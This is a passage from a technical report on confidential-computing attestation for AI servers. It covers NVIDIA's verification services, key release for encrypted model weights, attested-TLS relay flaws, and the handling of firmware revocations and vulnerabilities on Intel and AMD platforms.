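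The same terms cover the RIM and OCSP services, so operators that verify locally are still subject to the data collection. NVIDIA could in principle work out which of its chips are active, roughly where they connect from and how often they restart. Most operators will not mind, but a defence ministry might, as might an AI company that does not want its main supplier to know how fast it is expanding.

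### Working without NVIDIA's servers

The table lists several ways operators can reduce these dependencies. The first three can reduce dependence on the manufacturer's online services, but they do not change the root of trust.

| Remedy | Dependence on the services | Dependence on NVIDIA's root |
|---|---|---|
| Local verification | Removes the call to NRAS | Unchanged |
| Caching, including Trust Outpost | Reduced until the cached answers expire | Unchanged |
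| Second verifier | Reduced only if it checks GPU evidence itself | Unchanged |
| Independent firmware audit | Unchanged | Unchanged, but outsiders learn what NVIDIA has signed |
| Open root-of-trust design | Unchanged | Somewhat reduced, since outsiders can inspect the design |
| Owner-issued certificates | Reduced for device certificates | Reduced after enrolment |

In local verification, the relying party runs the checking software itself, which gives it control over the code and avoids sending the GPU's report to NVIDIA. But NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the local program still fetches reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA's cloud. Intel's local verifier also fetches this kind of data online. On a network with no outside connection, neither can complete verification unless the operator has supplied the data some other way.

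NVIDIA's *Integration Options*, a comparison for customers, rates local attestation's network dependency as "Medium" but also lists "Zero network dependencies after setup" among its benefits. Both can be true only if setup includes copying the data that the verifier would otherwise fetch.

Reference files are easy to copy. NVIDIA signs each one, so a verifier can get it from any source, and the file for a given firmware version should rarely change. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++*, a toolkit for building verifiers, can read the files from a local directory. Operators must decide how long to keep them. In a sample exchange recorded on an IETF wiki, the RIM service's response has no cache-control header, which servers normally use to specify how long a copy stays valid. In Intel's sample, the certificates behind the two reference files expire in October and December 2027, which limits how long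 copies can be used.

Certificate status is the main obstacle for an isolated site, because it must be recent to be useful. The sample response in NVIDIA's OCSP documentation, from September 2024, is valid for one day. If that is typical, the site has to bring in new responses every day or accept stale ones. A cached response also cannot contain a nonce that the verifier has just chosen. NVIDIA's results include a field for whether that nonce matched, so a relying party using cached responses would have to drop this check.

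NVIDIA sells a product called Trust Outpost that runs on the customer's premises and caches reference files and status responses. NVIDIA recommends it in *Customer-Managed Attestation* for "strict data sovereignty" and for air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

Trust Outpost removes the need to contact NVIDIA at every check, but the customer still depends on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* says the customer needs an attestation subscription and a service key that the product uses to log in to NVIDIA's services. An earlier version of *Integration Options* rated Trust Outpost's network dependency as "None", while the current version rates it as "Low". The newer rating seems more accurate. On a fully isolated network, somebody presumably has to carry the updates in.

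The customer gets the source code with the product, which NVIDIA does not offer for the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA still rates remote attestation "Highest" for security and the other two options "High". That ranking makes sense for a customer likely to misconfigure a verifier or forget to update it. It should probably be reversed for a customer whose main worry is an outage or a legal order served on NVIDIA.

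Adding a second verifier may not remove an operator's dependence on NVIDIA. Anyone can run Trustee, an open-source program that checks evidence and releases keys, but it sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation* guide for confidential containers. Intel Trust Authority normally does so too. With these settings, agreement between the two about a GPU is not independent confirmation, because both rely on NVIDIA's service.

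A second verifier with its own code for checking GPU reports would catch mistakes in NVIDIA's verifier and could apply a different policy on cases like pre-release drivers. But it would still take its root certificate and reference values from NVIDIA, so it could not catch a false certificate or a bad reference file.

### Relying less on the root

An independent audit would test the quality of the firmware that NVIDIA signs. Outsiders benefit fully only if they can match the audited source code to the firmware that GPUs run. This requires reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. An auditor could then compute the reference hash independently, and relying parties could compare attestation reports with that hash instead of NVIDIA's.

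ANSSI asks cloud providers for something similar. It wants the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine to be open source, and it wants users to be able to customize or at least reproduce the software above it. The provider adds those layers. The GPU's own firmware matters most here, and NVIDIA would have to agree to extend the same openness to it.

An open root-of-trust design goes further by publishing the plans for the circuitry that holds the chip's identity and checks its first firmware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have helped to develop, is a well-known example for data-centre chips. Several manufacturers can share such a design, and outsiders can look for flaws in it. But outsiders still cannot see whether the finished chip follows the published plans, and the manufacturer still issues the certificate. Openness therefore protects well against honest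 errors, less well against a government order, and not at all against theft of the provisioner's key.

Some NVIDIA systems already include a check by another company's hardware. Gu and colleagues report, based on an NVIDIA engineer's account, that on boards with a Microchip security controller, both the controller and the GPU's built-in code authenticate the firmware of the first security processor. This makes it harder to start the GPU with altered firmware, but it does not give the relying party another signature to check, because the attestation report still chains only to NVIDIA's root.

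Owner-issued certificates come closest to replacing the manufacturer's root. When a new server arrives, the owner checks the GPU's certificate chain up to NVIDIA once, preferably in a room it controls, and then signs a certificate for that chip's device identity key. Its verifiers accept only chips with an owner-issued certificate, so someone who later stole NVIDIA's provisioner key could not get a fake chip accepted. The owner can also revoke its certificates without waiting for NVIDIA. A list of approved chips has much the same effect, and NVIDIA's results already include a unique identifier for each GPU that such a list could use.

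The company still has to trust that the key was secret when the chip left the factory and that the firmware is sound. A cloud operator can easily enrol its own servers, but an AI company that rents them wants protection from the operator, so it cannot rely on the operator's certificates. The AI company has to enrol the machines itself, which means seeing them before the operator has had a chance to substitute anything. This is feasible for a long lease of a few hundred servers, but not for GPUs rented by the hour.

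The other serious attempt to reduce reliance on a single root of trust is Apple's rule that attestation must rest on two independent vendors. It works only when both vendors vouch for the same thing. On the ordinary server described earlier, Intel vouches for the processor and NVIDIA for the GPU, so neither can make up for a failure by the other.

### The European objection

These dependencies have become a political issue in Europe, where many governments want to keep sensitive data out of reach of foreign law. Most of the companies that sign attestation reports are American, which weakens the appeal of confidential computing as a way to use American cloud providers without trusting them.

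In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, a talk to internet engineers in Vienna, Sardar (2026), a researcher at TU Dresden, argued that European sovereignty is "broken" because users must trust chip manufacturers outside Europe, whose supply chains are open to attack. Germany's cyber security agency, the BSI, also questions whether the technology provides real sovereignty, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, a summary of reporting by The Register. The NCSC, Switzerland's cyber security centre, makes the more modest point that users have to trust the hardware supplier.

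ANSSI sets the rules for France's SecNumCloud label for trusted cloud services, so its position has practical consequences. It concluded that confidential computing is not sufficient on its own to meet section 19.6 of those rules, which concerns protection from non-European law. Its reasoning starts from the manufacturers' promises, which explicitly exclude attacks by the manufacturer itself, by anyone in its supply chain and by states with the power to coerce it. Those promises therefore do not cover the state coercion that section 19.6 is meant to guard against.

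On the other side, Sovereign Cloud Stack (2023), a European open-source cloud project, argues that confidential computing strengthens sovereignty if it is "implemented well", because users can check a remote machine before sharing secrets with it. The manufacturers' own reply is less substantial. NVIDIA's closest equivalent is Trust Outpost, which it markets for data sovereignty. Trust Outpost keeps the checking in Europe and would reduce the disruption if a government ordered NVIDIA to stop serving a customer. It does not address Sardar's objection, which is about who made the chip and who holds the root key.

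The two camps are partly addressing different adversaries, since Sovereign Cloud Stack is concerned with the cloud operator and Sardar with the chip maker. Even against the cloud operator, ANSSI trusts the technology less than Sovereign Cloud Stack does and advises users not to rely on it if they consider the provider untrusted or hostile. The two threats are also linked, because a false device certificate is useful only to someone who can also put an impostor in the path of the customer's data, and the cloud provider is best placed to do that.

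The US government can order both the provider and the manufacturer to cooperate when both are American. If a European company runs the servers and only the chips are American, the US government would need another way into the building or the network. Attestation reports would look the same in both cases because the chips are the same. A European buyer who cannot avoid American chips can still choose who operates them, and that choice probably protects sovereignty more than any technical remedy available today.

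## Releasing secret keys to an attested machine

A relying party that accepts the manufacturer's root still needs a safe way to give the machine its secrets. An attested deployment uses at least six kinds of key, which different parties create and store.

| Key | Who creates it | Where it lives | How long it lasts | What its loss exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | NVIDIA, at manufacture | Fuses inside the GPU | The life of the chip | The GPU's identity, which a program could then assume |
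| Attestation key | The GPU, from a fused secret and its firmware measurements | Inside the GPU | Until the firmware changes | The GPU's reports, which a thief could forge |
| CPU-GPU session keys (44 on an H100) | The kernel driver and the GPU together | The confidential virtual machine and the GPU | One session | Data and commands passing between the two |
| Verifier's token-signing key | Whoever runs the verifier | The verifier's servers | Until its operator replaces it | The secrets of every relying party that accepts the verifier's results |
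| Model decryption key | The model's owner | The key-release service, then each approved virtual machine | Until the owner re-encrypts the weights | The weights, to anyone who has the encrypted file |
| Connection (TLS) key | Software in the confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine's memory | One connection, or as long as its certificate | Prompts and other secrets that clients send to an impostor |

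Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys that NVIDIA uses to protect different parts of the traffic. Six protect commands, memory transfers and fault reports passing through the GPU's control processor. Another six protect work and memory-erasure commands sent to a security processor. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has four keys, one for each direction for ordinary programs and the same for the kernel (8 × 2 × 2). All 44 keys come from one shared secret, so using separate keys limits the damage if a single key leaks but not if the shared secret does.

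Most of these keys are outside the model owner's control, but the owner can withhold the model decryption key from any machine that fails attestation.

### From request to decrypted weights

ANSSI recommends cryptographically tying the decryption of sensitive data to attestation, so that the data stays unreadable on a machine that has not passed. For a company sending encrypted weights to a rented server, the exchange outlined earlier becomes five steps:

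1. The company encrypts the weights, stores the encrypted file where the server can fetch it, and gives the release service the model decryption key and a policy.
2. When the confidential virtual machine starts, a program inside it generates a temporary pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected memory and requests the model key.
3. After receiving a nonce, the program sends back the processor's and GPU's reports. The processor's report contains a hash of the temporary public key, so the host cannot substitute a key of its own.
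4. If the verifier's result satisfies the policy, the release service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key, which engineers call wrapping. Only the matching private key can unwrap it.
5. The program unwraps the model key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU under the session keys.

Operators already have tools for handing out secrets, but most do not check attestation evidence. In Kubernetes, which many operators use to run software containers, a program identifies itself with an account, and a secrets broker returns the secrets that policy allows for that account. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out that the broker relies on the Kubernetes control plane. The server's owner often runs the control plane, so an ordinary broker would depend on the party that the company wants to exclude.

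The same administrator can be a problem after attestation has passed. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) note in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a shell inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. Their system therefore releases keys in two stages. The release service first checks the processor and the GPU, then gives a signing key to a small module in the virtual machine's kernel. The module hashes the AI application and signs the hash. The service sends the decryption key only after checking the signed hash, and only to the application.

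The virtual machine's kernel also has memory dumps disabled, so that the administrator cannot copy the key out of the application's memory. In tests with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one H200, Schambach and colleagues measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. The second stage is reliable only if the kernel enforcing it is, so the first stage has to measure that kernel.

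### A sample policy

The policy below would suit a server with one GPU. Its names and values are invented.

| Policy line | What it demands |
|---|---|
| `cpu.type = TDX` and `cpu.debug = off` | A genuine Intel confidential virtual machine that the host cannot inspect through debugging |
| `cpu.firmware = UpToDate` | Processor firmware with Intel's current approval |
| `vm.measurement = 4be1 or 77c0` | One of two approved software releases |
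| `gpu.result = true` | A GPU that passed every check |
| `gpu.driver = D7` and `gpu.vbios = V3` | Particular firmware releases, since a match alone could mean an old one |
| `gpu.id in approved list` | A GPU that the company has enrolled |
| `report.key_hash = hash(request.public_key)` | Evidence from the virtual machine that will receive the key |
| `result.age < 5 minutes` | A recent result |
| `release = model-A` | Access to this model's key and no other |

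The second software release lets the operator update servers one at a time. After the last server is updated, somebody has to remove the old release's value from the policy, or the policy will keep accepting a release the company no longer wants.

The firmware line is likely to cause the most trouble. The machine in Intel's sample, rated "OutOfDate", would get no key under this policy. If Intel lowered the rating of a processor already in use, the server would keep running but could not get its key after a restart. A company could accept the known flaw for two weeks to allow time for patching. It should decide this before the first outage, because an engineer trying to restore service will be tempted to delete the firmware line from the policy.

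Companies can enforce such a policy with existing software such as Trustee, which Schambach and colleagues use to attest the virtual machine. A verifier normally needs separate checking code for each type of processor. *TrustMee* (2026) describes an extension to Trustee in which the attesting machine supplies this code, written for AMD and Intel processors, along with its evidence. This could save operators maintenance work, but the relying party then needs a separate reason to trust the code.

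### Who controls the release service

Anyone who can change the policy can decide who gets the key. A dishonest administrator could approve a program that copies the key, or might be able to read it directly if the service keeps its keys in ordinary memory. In either case, the rented server's attestation would look normal.

The key-release service is usually safest when the model's owner runs it on machines the owner controls. The owner then has to keep it available, because no server can start without it. A cloud provider can run it more conveniently, but the provider then controls a key it was not supposed to have. An independent company avoids that conflict but is one more party to trust.

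Customers can also give up control by keeping a commercial product's default settings. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026), a press release, describes how SCRT Labs added Intel's verification service to its SecretVM hosting product. A new SecretVM comes with SCRT Labs' own Intel credentials and policy, so SCRT Labs decides what passes unless the customer changes the settings. Customers can add their own policies and get a separate token for each. A release service could then require passing results under both the operator's policy and an auditor's. This would split control over the policy but would not reduce dependence on Intel, which would still sign both tokens.

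Schambach and colleagues protect the release service by running it in its own trusted execution environment. Users attest the service before they send it a policy, so they can confirm which program will handle their keys. This should prevent an administrator from reading the keys in memory or quietly replacing the software. But if the service and the AI server use the same type of processor, one flaw in that processor could expose both.

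A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without letting anyone export it, so an administrator cannot leave with a copy of the owner's master key. The module will still wrap a model key for any recipient its rules allow, so it does little to prevent misuse if the same administrator sets those rules.

Split control prevents any one administrator from releasing the model key alone. The owner can require two people to approve every policy change, or divide the key between two release services with different administrators. In the second arrangement, the virtual machine must pass both services' checks to reconstruct the key, so an outage at either service prevents new machines from starting. For a valuable model, two-person approval of policy changes seems the minimum, and it adds little work because policies should not change often.

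### A released key cannot be recalled

After step 5, the virtual machine has the key and the GPU has the weights. If the company later stops trusting the machine, the release service can refuse its next key request, but this does not remove the key or weights already in memory. NVIDIA notes that attestation adds no latency to individual inference requests once a workload is running. These requests don't trigger attestation, so they give the company no chance to withdraw its approval.

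According to Gu and colleagues, when a GPU is reset, its security processor can delete the session keys and wipe the memory before the rest of the system can read it. But the server's owner controls the power and the host software, so the company cannot force a reset remotely. It can instruct the program inside the virtual machine to erase the weights and stop, which works if both the program and the machine's protection are still intact.

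Short-lived keys automate this request. The release service grants permission for, say, 12 hours, and the program must renew it or erase the weights. A machine that no longer meets the policy should then stop within 12 hours. The main drawback is that every machine now depends on the release service and any verifier behind it, so an outage longer than 12 hours would stop compliant machines too.

Restarting the virtual machine at each renewal adds a delay. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) measured a boot time of about 18 seconds for a confidential virtual machine. They consider repeated boots and full attestation too much overhead for AI agents that start on demand, so their system reuses measurements of the unchanging platform and attests only the parts that differ. By contrast, a model server that runs for weeks would spend only 0.04% of its time on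 two 18-second boots a day, although reloading a large model would probably take longer than the boot.

Key rotation is quick but gives limited protection. Companies commonly encrypt a large file, such as a model's weights, with one key and then encrypt that key with a master key. Rotating the master key takes almost no time because only the small file key has to be re-encrypted. This helps if someone has stolen the old master key but has not yet used it. It does not stop a machine that already received the file key from decrypting the weights.

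Re-encrypting the weights under a new file key prevents the old key from decrypting the new copy, but it is much more work. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending that to one site over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 13 minutes, and the company must also update every server that uses the file and delete the old copies. Anyone who saved the old encrypted file and its key can still read it.

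A company that suspects one key has leaked but believes the encrypted file is safe should re-encrypt it with a new key. If an attacker may have both, the old weights are already exposed and the money is better spent on protecting the next version. Giving each new model version its own key makes this easier, since the company has to distribute a new file anyway.

### Tying the report to the connection

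Wrapping ensures that only the holder of one particular private key can recover the model key. Customers who send prompts need similar assurance for a connection that stays open. Most such connections use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. During the opening handshake, the server presents a public key and the two sides agree on secret keys for the session.

A client cannot tell from a valid report alone where that connection ends. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a failure in which the client sends a secret to a receiver that an attacker can read, while the genuine service still does the expected computation. The customer would get a normal answer and have no reason to suspect a problem.

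In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the client hashes the public key from the actual handshake and compares the result with the value in the processor's report. The two values differ if the connection ends anywhere other than the approved machine. An intermediary that only forwards encrypted traffic to that machine causes no mismatch and does no harm, because the keys and the readable text stay inside the protected machine.

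The client also has to check the program itself, because a modified program can keep the original's name and have a connection key that matches its report. The verifier therefore has to compare the program's measurements with those approved for that name.

### The 2026 analysis of attested TLS

Researchers have found two general ways this tie can fail. In a diversion, the client connects to a machine other than the intended one, possibly one with the same approved software. In a relay, the client accepts evidence from another machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, by Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS protocol and on a draft internet standard. According to an IETF draft on the security of remote attestation, these attacks are possible when the evidence lacks a unique hardware identifier.

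Sardar then led a formal analysis of relays using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The team tested seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake, and SC Media reports that none of them prevented relays. Cocos AI, which makes a platform for joint computation on private data, published a response called *confidential-computing TLS and TEEs*. The company lists four affected systems: its own product, Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

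OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the public vulnerability record, names only Cocos AI. It lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both AMD and Intel processors, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It also rates the attack as complex and requiring local access, and the attacker must already have extracted a temporary connection key. These conditions make the flaw less serious than one that would let an attacker defeat attestation at will.

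Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that AMD's firmware signs the value supplied by the virtual machine without interpreting it. A valid report can therefore contain the right public key even if the machine generated the private key badly or someone else also holds it. They mention a flaw that could make some AMD processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, but do not claim that it compromised any particular attested connection.

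Several developers accepted the findings. Sardar and colleagues say they sent their first report to a vendor on 7 October 2025, more than five months before the CVE appeared on 26 March 2026. The consortium archived its implementation in July. In September, Privasys, another developer, archived its code for attestation during the handshake, and it now attests afterwards. Cocos AI published two more advisories in August, both with a severity of 9.1.

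Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July, and a further record, CVE-2026-100835, followed on 27 September. According to OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks. (CVE-2026-100835)* (2026), versions before 1.16.0 accepted a valid report with the expected measurements regardless of which machine had produced it. Contrast users should check that they have at least that version. Sardar and colleagues list no acknowledgement from Meta in their timeline, and still considered its implementation vulnerable in September.

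Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the research but disputes headlines claiming that the core of confidential computing is broken. Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing software, attributes the flaw to one way of building the protocol rather than to the hardware or remote attestation itself. This seems right, because the signatures on the attestation reports still work and developers can change how they use them. Customers whose products contain the faulty protocol still have to wait for that change.

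Sardar and colleagues want developers to attest immediately after the handshake. They argue that the evidence must depend on a secret shared by the two ends of the connection, which a machine elsewhere would not have. By that argument, including a public key or certificate fingerprint in the report is not enough if an attacker already has the matching private key. The same objection would apply to SecretVM, whose tokens contain the fingerprint of the server's TLS certificate.

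*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a different defence, in which the machine proves which organization it belongs to. The client can then reject the machine unless it trusts that organization to prevent physical attacks. This would help against both diversions and relays if an attacker needs physical access to extract a key. Sardar and colleagues argue that keys can also leak through faulty software or weak random numbers, and proof of ownership would not prevent that.

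The IETF has not settled on a standard for attested TLS. Its SEAT working group is developing one and, according to SC Media, is making formal verification part of the process. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn on 23 July 2026. A successor keeps attestation during the handshake and adds a second method for repeated checks afterwards. Sardar and colleagues argue that attestation during the handshake adds complexity but no security benefit beyond what the second method can provide alone. Their own document is also only an individual draft, although ESORICS, a European security conference, accepted the underlying paper after peer review.

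Relying parties can meanwhile restrict access to a list of approved machines, as in the sample policy. Working group participants have asked how a relying party would get the legitimate hardware identifiers. As with owner-issued certificates, this is hardest for customers who rent their machines, who would probably have to get the list from the cloud provider.

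## Withdrawing trust from devices, firmware and copied keys

A machine that passed attestation last month may be found unsafe today. The problem could lie in one GPU, a driver version that thousands of GPUs share, or the firmware of a whole line of processors. Manufacturers withdraw trust differently in each case, and the repair the operator has to make also differs.

| What loses trust | Machines affected | What the relying party sees | Repair |
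|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's certificate | That GPU | "Revoked" for the GPU's certificate chain | Replace the GPU |
| A driver or VBIOS version | Every GPU running that version | "Revoked" for the certificate on the version's reference file | Install another version |
| A processor platform's security level | Every server of that type with older firmware | A lower rating from Intel, or a version number below AMD's minimum | Update the firmware |

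NVIDIA could also revoke a certificate higher up the chain, such as the provisioner certificate. Every GPU below that certificate would then fail attestation, including those with nothing wrong with them.

### NVIDIA's statuses

When a verifier checks a certificate, NVIDIA's status service returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Unknown" means the service does not recognize the certificate, which is a bad sign for a chip that is supposed to be NVIDIA's.

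Version 3 of NVIDIA's result format has separate statuses for the GPU, the driver's reference file and the VBIOS's reference file, so an operator can tell whether to order a new GPU or install new software. Version 2 has a single true-or-false field for each chain. That field also covers expiry and whether the chain belongs to NVIDIA, so "false" could mean any of these problems.

The newer format also gives the reason for a revocation. One reason is "certificate hold", a suspension that the issuer can lift, which NVIDIA uses for pre-release drivers. The result includes a warning when a certificate is on hold. A relying party that accepts these drivers should at least record the warning, so that it can find the machines running them if NVIDIA makes the revocation permanent.

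NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement if the status service reports an ordinary revocation of a certificate in the GPU's chain. A revoked driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable", and the user must switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked. The guide mentions no grace period for either case.

### Security levels on Intel and AMD processors

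Intel rates the whole platform. The rating covers the processor's firmware and the other components that protect a confidential virtual machine. Intel defines the main ratings as follows:

- `UpToDate` means that the platform has the latest patches and that no known security advisories apply.
- `SWHardeningNeeded` means that the patches are current, but some vulnerabilities need changes to the software inside the protected machine.
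- `ConfigurationNeeded` means that the patches are current, but the hardware needs different settings.
- `OutOfDate` means that the platform's patches are behind.

Another rating combines the two middle ones, which require different responses. A model owner can fix the software in its own virtual machine and use the measurements to confirm that the fixed version is running. But the server's owner controls the hardware settings, so the model owner has to ask for any change to them.

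Intel raises the required level through Trusted Computing Base Recovery. It adds newly signed components to the trusted computing base, and all the relevant parties must then deploy them, according to its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. The ratings do not have to change on the same day. Intel warns that an immediate change to "out of date" could deny service to a large share of a relying party's users, so it uses grace periods to give them time to update.

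Intel lets whoever verifies the report choose which checks to run, and they can request Intel's newest reference data early or wait for the normal release. Two companies could therefore rate the same server differently at the same time without either making a mistake.

An Intel server can also become too old to pass attestation. Free security updates end on a fixed date for each product, after which Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. On a later date, Intel stops assessing the product for vulnerabilities, and from the next recovery onward the platform can no longer get a positive result. Buyers of used servers should check these dates, because a machine that still works well may soon fail attestation.

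AMD's security bulletins list the minimum firmware version for each processor series, and its attestation reports contain the version a machine is running. A relying party that checks AMD reports itself has to follow the bulletins and update its policy by hand, or pay someone to do so.

### When the status query gets no answer

NVIDIA's remote service has separate error codes for a failed status query (5001), a revoked certificate (5002) and an unknown one (5003). According to NVIDIA, each comes with an empty set of claims, so a program that reads only the claims cannot tell a network fault from a revoked GPU. The relying party should refuse the machine after a 5002 or 5003, because the status service has reported the certificate as revoked or unknown. After a 5001, the relying party can choose whether to accept the machine.

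When a revocation query fails, the verifier can refuse the machine, which keeps it from starting, or accept it, which lets anyone who can block the query get around revocation. The risk of blocking depends on where the verifier runs. A verifier on the rented server sends its queries through the host, which can block them. If the verifier runs on the company's own premises, the host is not in the path and a failure is more likely to be an ordinary fault.

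Refusing to release keys during an outage often disrupts fewer servers than operators fear, because servers that are already running have their keys. Suppose 2% of a fleet of 5,000 servers, or 100 servers, restarts on a normal day. A six-hour outage would keep about 25 of them from coming back, which is 0.5% of the fleet. The disruption would be much greater after a power failure, or if every server had to renew a short-lived key during the outage.

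As a compromise, the relying party can accept the last "good" answer for a device until that answer expires, which in NVIDIA's sample is 24 hours after the service produced it. Known machines can then restart during a short outage, but a machine that the verifier has never seen gets no key because it has no stored answer. A device revoked just after its last answer could still pass verification for almost a day. The company also has to run its own verifier, because NVIDIA's remote service makes its own status queries.

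For a company with a stable fleet, this seems a better default than accepting every machine during an outage. But a company whose most valuable asset is its model should probably refuse anyway, since a few hours without some of its servers would do less lasting damage than having the model copied, which it could not undo.

### A revoked version on 5,000 servers

Suppose NVIDIA revokes a driver version that runs on all 5,000 servers. A replacement is available and has passed the company's tests. Each server is out of service for an hour while it updates, and the operator can update at most 1,000 at a time.

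With immediate refusal, the company tells every server to stop. The operator updates 1,000 servers an hour, so the first batch is down for one hour and the last for five. The total loss is 1,000 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 15,000 server-hours.

With staged replacement, the operator takes 250 servers out of service each hour and finishes in 20 hours. The first batch stops using the revoked version immediately and the last batch stops after 19 hours, so the servers use it for a total of 250 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 47,500 server-hours.

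With a 14-day grace period, the operator fits the updates into normal maintenance. If it spreads them evenly, the average server runs the revoked version for another seven days, or 840,000 server-hours across 5,000 servers (5,000 × 168 hours).

| Approach | Server-hours on the revoked version | Server-hours out of service | Lowest capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate refusal | 0 | 15,000 | 0% |
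| Staged replacement | 47,500 | 5,000 | 95% |
| 14-day grace period | 840,000 | 5,000 | More than 99% |

Staged replacement allows about a seventeenth of the exposure that the grace period does, and the company loses no more service in total. It needs 5% spare capacity for a day, which many fleets have. It should be the normal choice when a tested replacement exists. Immediate refusal makes sense if someone is already exploiting the flaw and the company does not trust the server's owner.

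Servers that are already running keep their keys, so changing the policy at the key-release service would not by itself stop them immediately. If 2% of the 5,000 servers restart each day, 4,900 would still be running the revoked driver 24 hours later. To stop them sooner, the company has to instruct the software on those servers to shut down.

The release service can reject the old version from the start of a staged replacement, because each server requests its key again only after it has been updated. If a server crashes before its scheduled update, the operator updates it before restarting it.

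A grace period is more awkward because the relying party has to accept a machine that failed verification. NVIDIA's remote service might not return the details needed to justify this, since error 5002 comes with empty claims. The relying party would then need its own verifier to show that everything except the revoked certificate had passed. The exception should cover only one driver version and have an end date. Intel's ratings make a grace period easier, because Intel Trust Authority can still issue a token for a platform rated `OutOfDate`.

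Sometimes the company has no good alternative to a grace period. The new driver may break its software, or the server's manufacturer may not have released the firmware update yet.

### An AMD flaw, from report to disclosure

Manufacturers usually know about real flaws months before their customers do, whereas in the example everyone learns of the problem on the day of the revocation. The flaw CVE-2025-54510 could let a malicious host read the memory of confidential virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported it to AMD in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

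AMD's bulletin on the flaw, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), dates the first fixed firmware to 26 November 2025. AMD published the bulletin 139 days later, on 14 April 2026. The public vulnerability record followed on 16 April, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54510* (2026).

| Date | Event | What a relying party could know | What it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Researchers report the flaw to AMD | Nothing about the flaw | Nothing useful, because no fixed version existed |
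| 26 November to 15 December 2025 | AMD dates its fixed firmware for the main server processors | That newer firmware existed, but not that it fixed this flaw | The newest version, as a general rule |
| 14 April 2026 | AMD publishes its bulletin | The flaw, the affected processors and the fixed versions | The exact minimum for each processor series |
| 16 April 2026 | The public record appears | The same facts, now in the databases that scanning tools read | The same minimums |

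During the winter, patched and vulnerable machines already had different version numbers in their attestation reports. A relying party that always required the newest firmware would have excluded the vulnerable machines without knowing they were vulnerable. This is a good reason to require recent firmware as a rule instead of waiting for bulletins. But customers get AMD's firmware through server makers, who may take weeks or months to release an update, and a strict rule would stop servers whose owners could not yet comply.

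AMD also had a reason to wait, because publishing the details in November would have alerted attackers to the flaw while most servers were still vulnerable. The delay helped operators who were installing the update, but it did much less for model owners who did not trust their operators, since those owners had no way to know they should insist on the update.

Since April, relying parties have been able to enforce the fix with the minimum version numbers in the bulletin. AMD writes them in hexadecimal:

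| Processor series | Minimum SEV-SNP firmware version |
|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 0x1D (29), along with a separate marker for the fix |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 0x1C (28) |
| EPYC 9005 | 0x5 (5) |

The policy has to identify the processor series before it compares versions, because no single minimum would work for every series. A minimum of 5 would accept vulnerable 9004 processors, and a minimum of 28 would reject a 9005 that has the fix.

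Once the policy is correct, a host with old firmware should not be able to bypass it by claiming a newer version, because AMD's attestation key depends on the firmware version.

Relying parties should not set their priorities by the severity score alone. AMD gave this flaw 5.9 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs administrator rights on the host. That requirement is a real obstacle on an ordinary server, but confidential computing is meant to protect against the host's administrator, so the score understates the flaw's severity there.

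The minimum versions also keep changing. In May 2026, AMD (2026) published another group of vulnerabilities, some affecting SEV-SNP. For a different flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* sets a minimum version for the processor's microcode, which the attestation report lists separately. A model owner can't tell from a new minimum whether someone exploited the flaw in the months before the fix. An owner who suspects this has to treat the keys it released in that period as exposed.

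### Copied attestation keys

Requiring a minimum version works because the attestation report shows something that all the unsafe machines have in common. If someone copies an attestation key from a healthy machine, the relying party has no comparable sign to look for. According to SC Media, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to current Intel and AMD servers could obtain the servers' attestation keys.

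A program that holds such a key can sign any measurements the relying party expects. The certificate is genuine, and the platform's rating depends on the machine the key came from. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses this technology, describes a forged report that received Intel's best rating, `UpToDate`. Installing every patch gives no protection against this attack, because the patches do not stop the key from leaking this way.

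The finding affects NVIDIA's customers even if the GPU's own key is safe, because trust in the GPU's evidence depends on the processor's report. The researchers told SecurityWeek, a trade publication, that their attack therefore also breaks GPU attestation.

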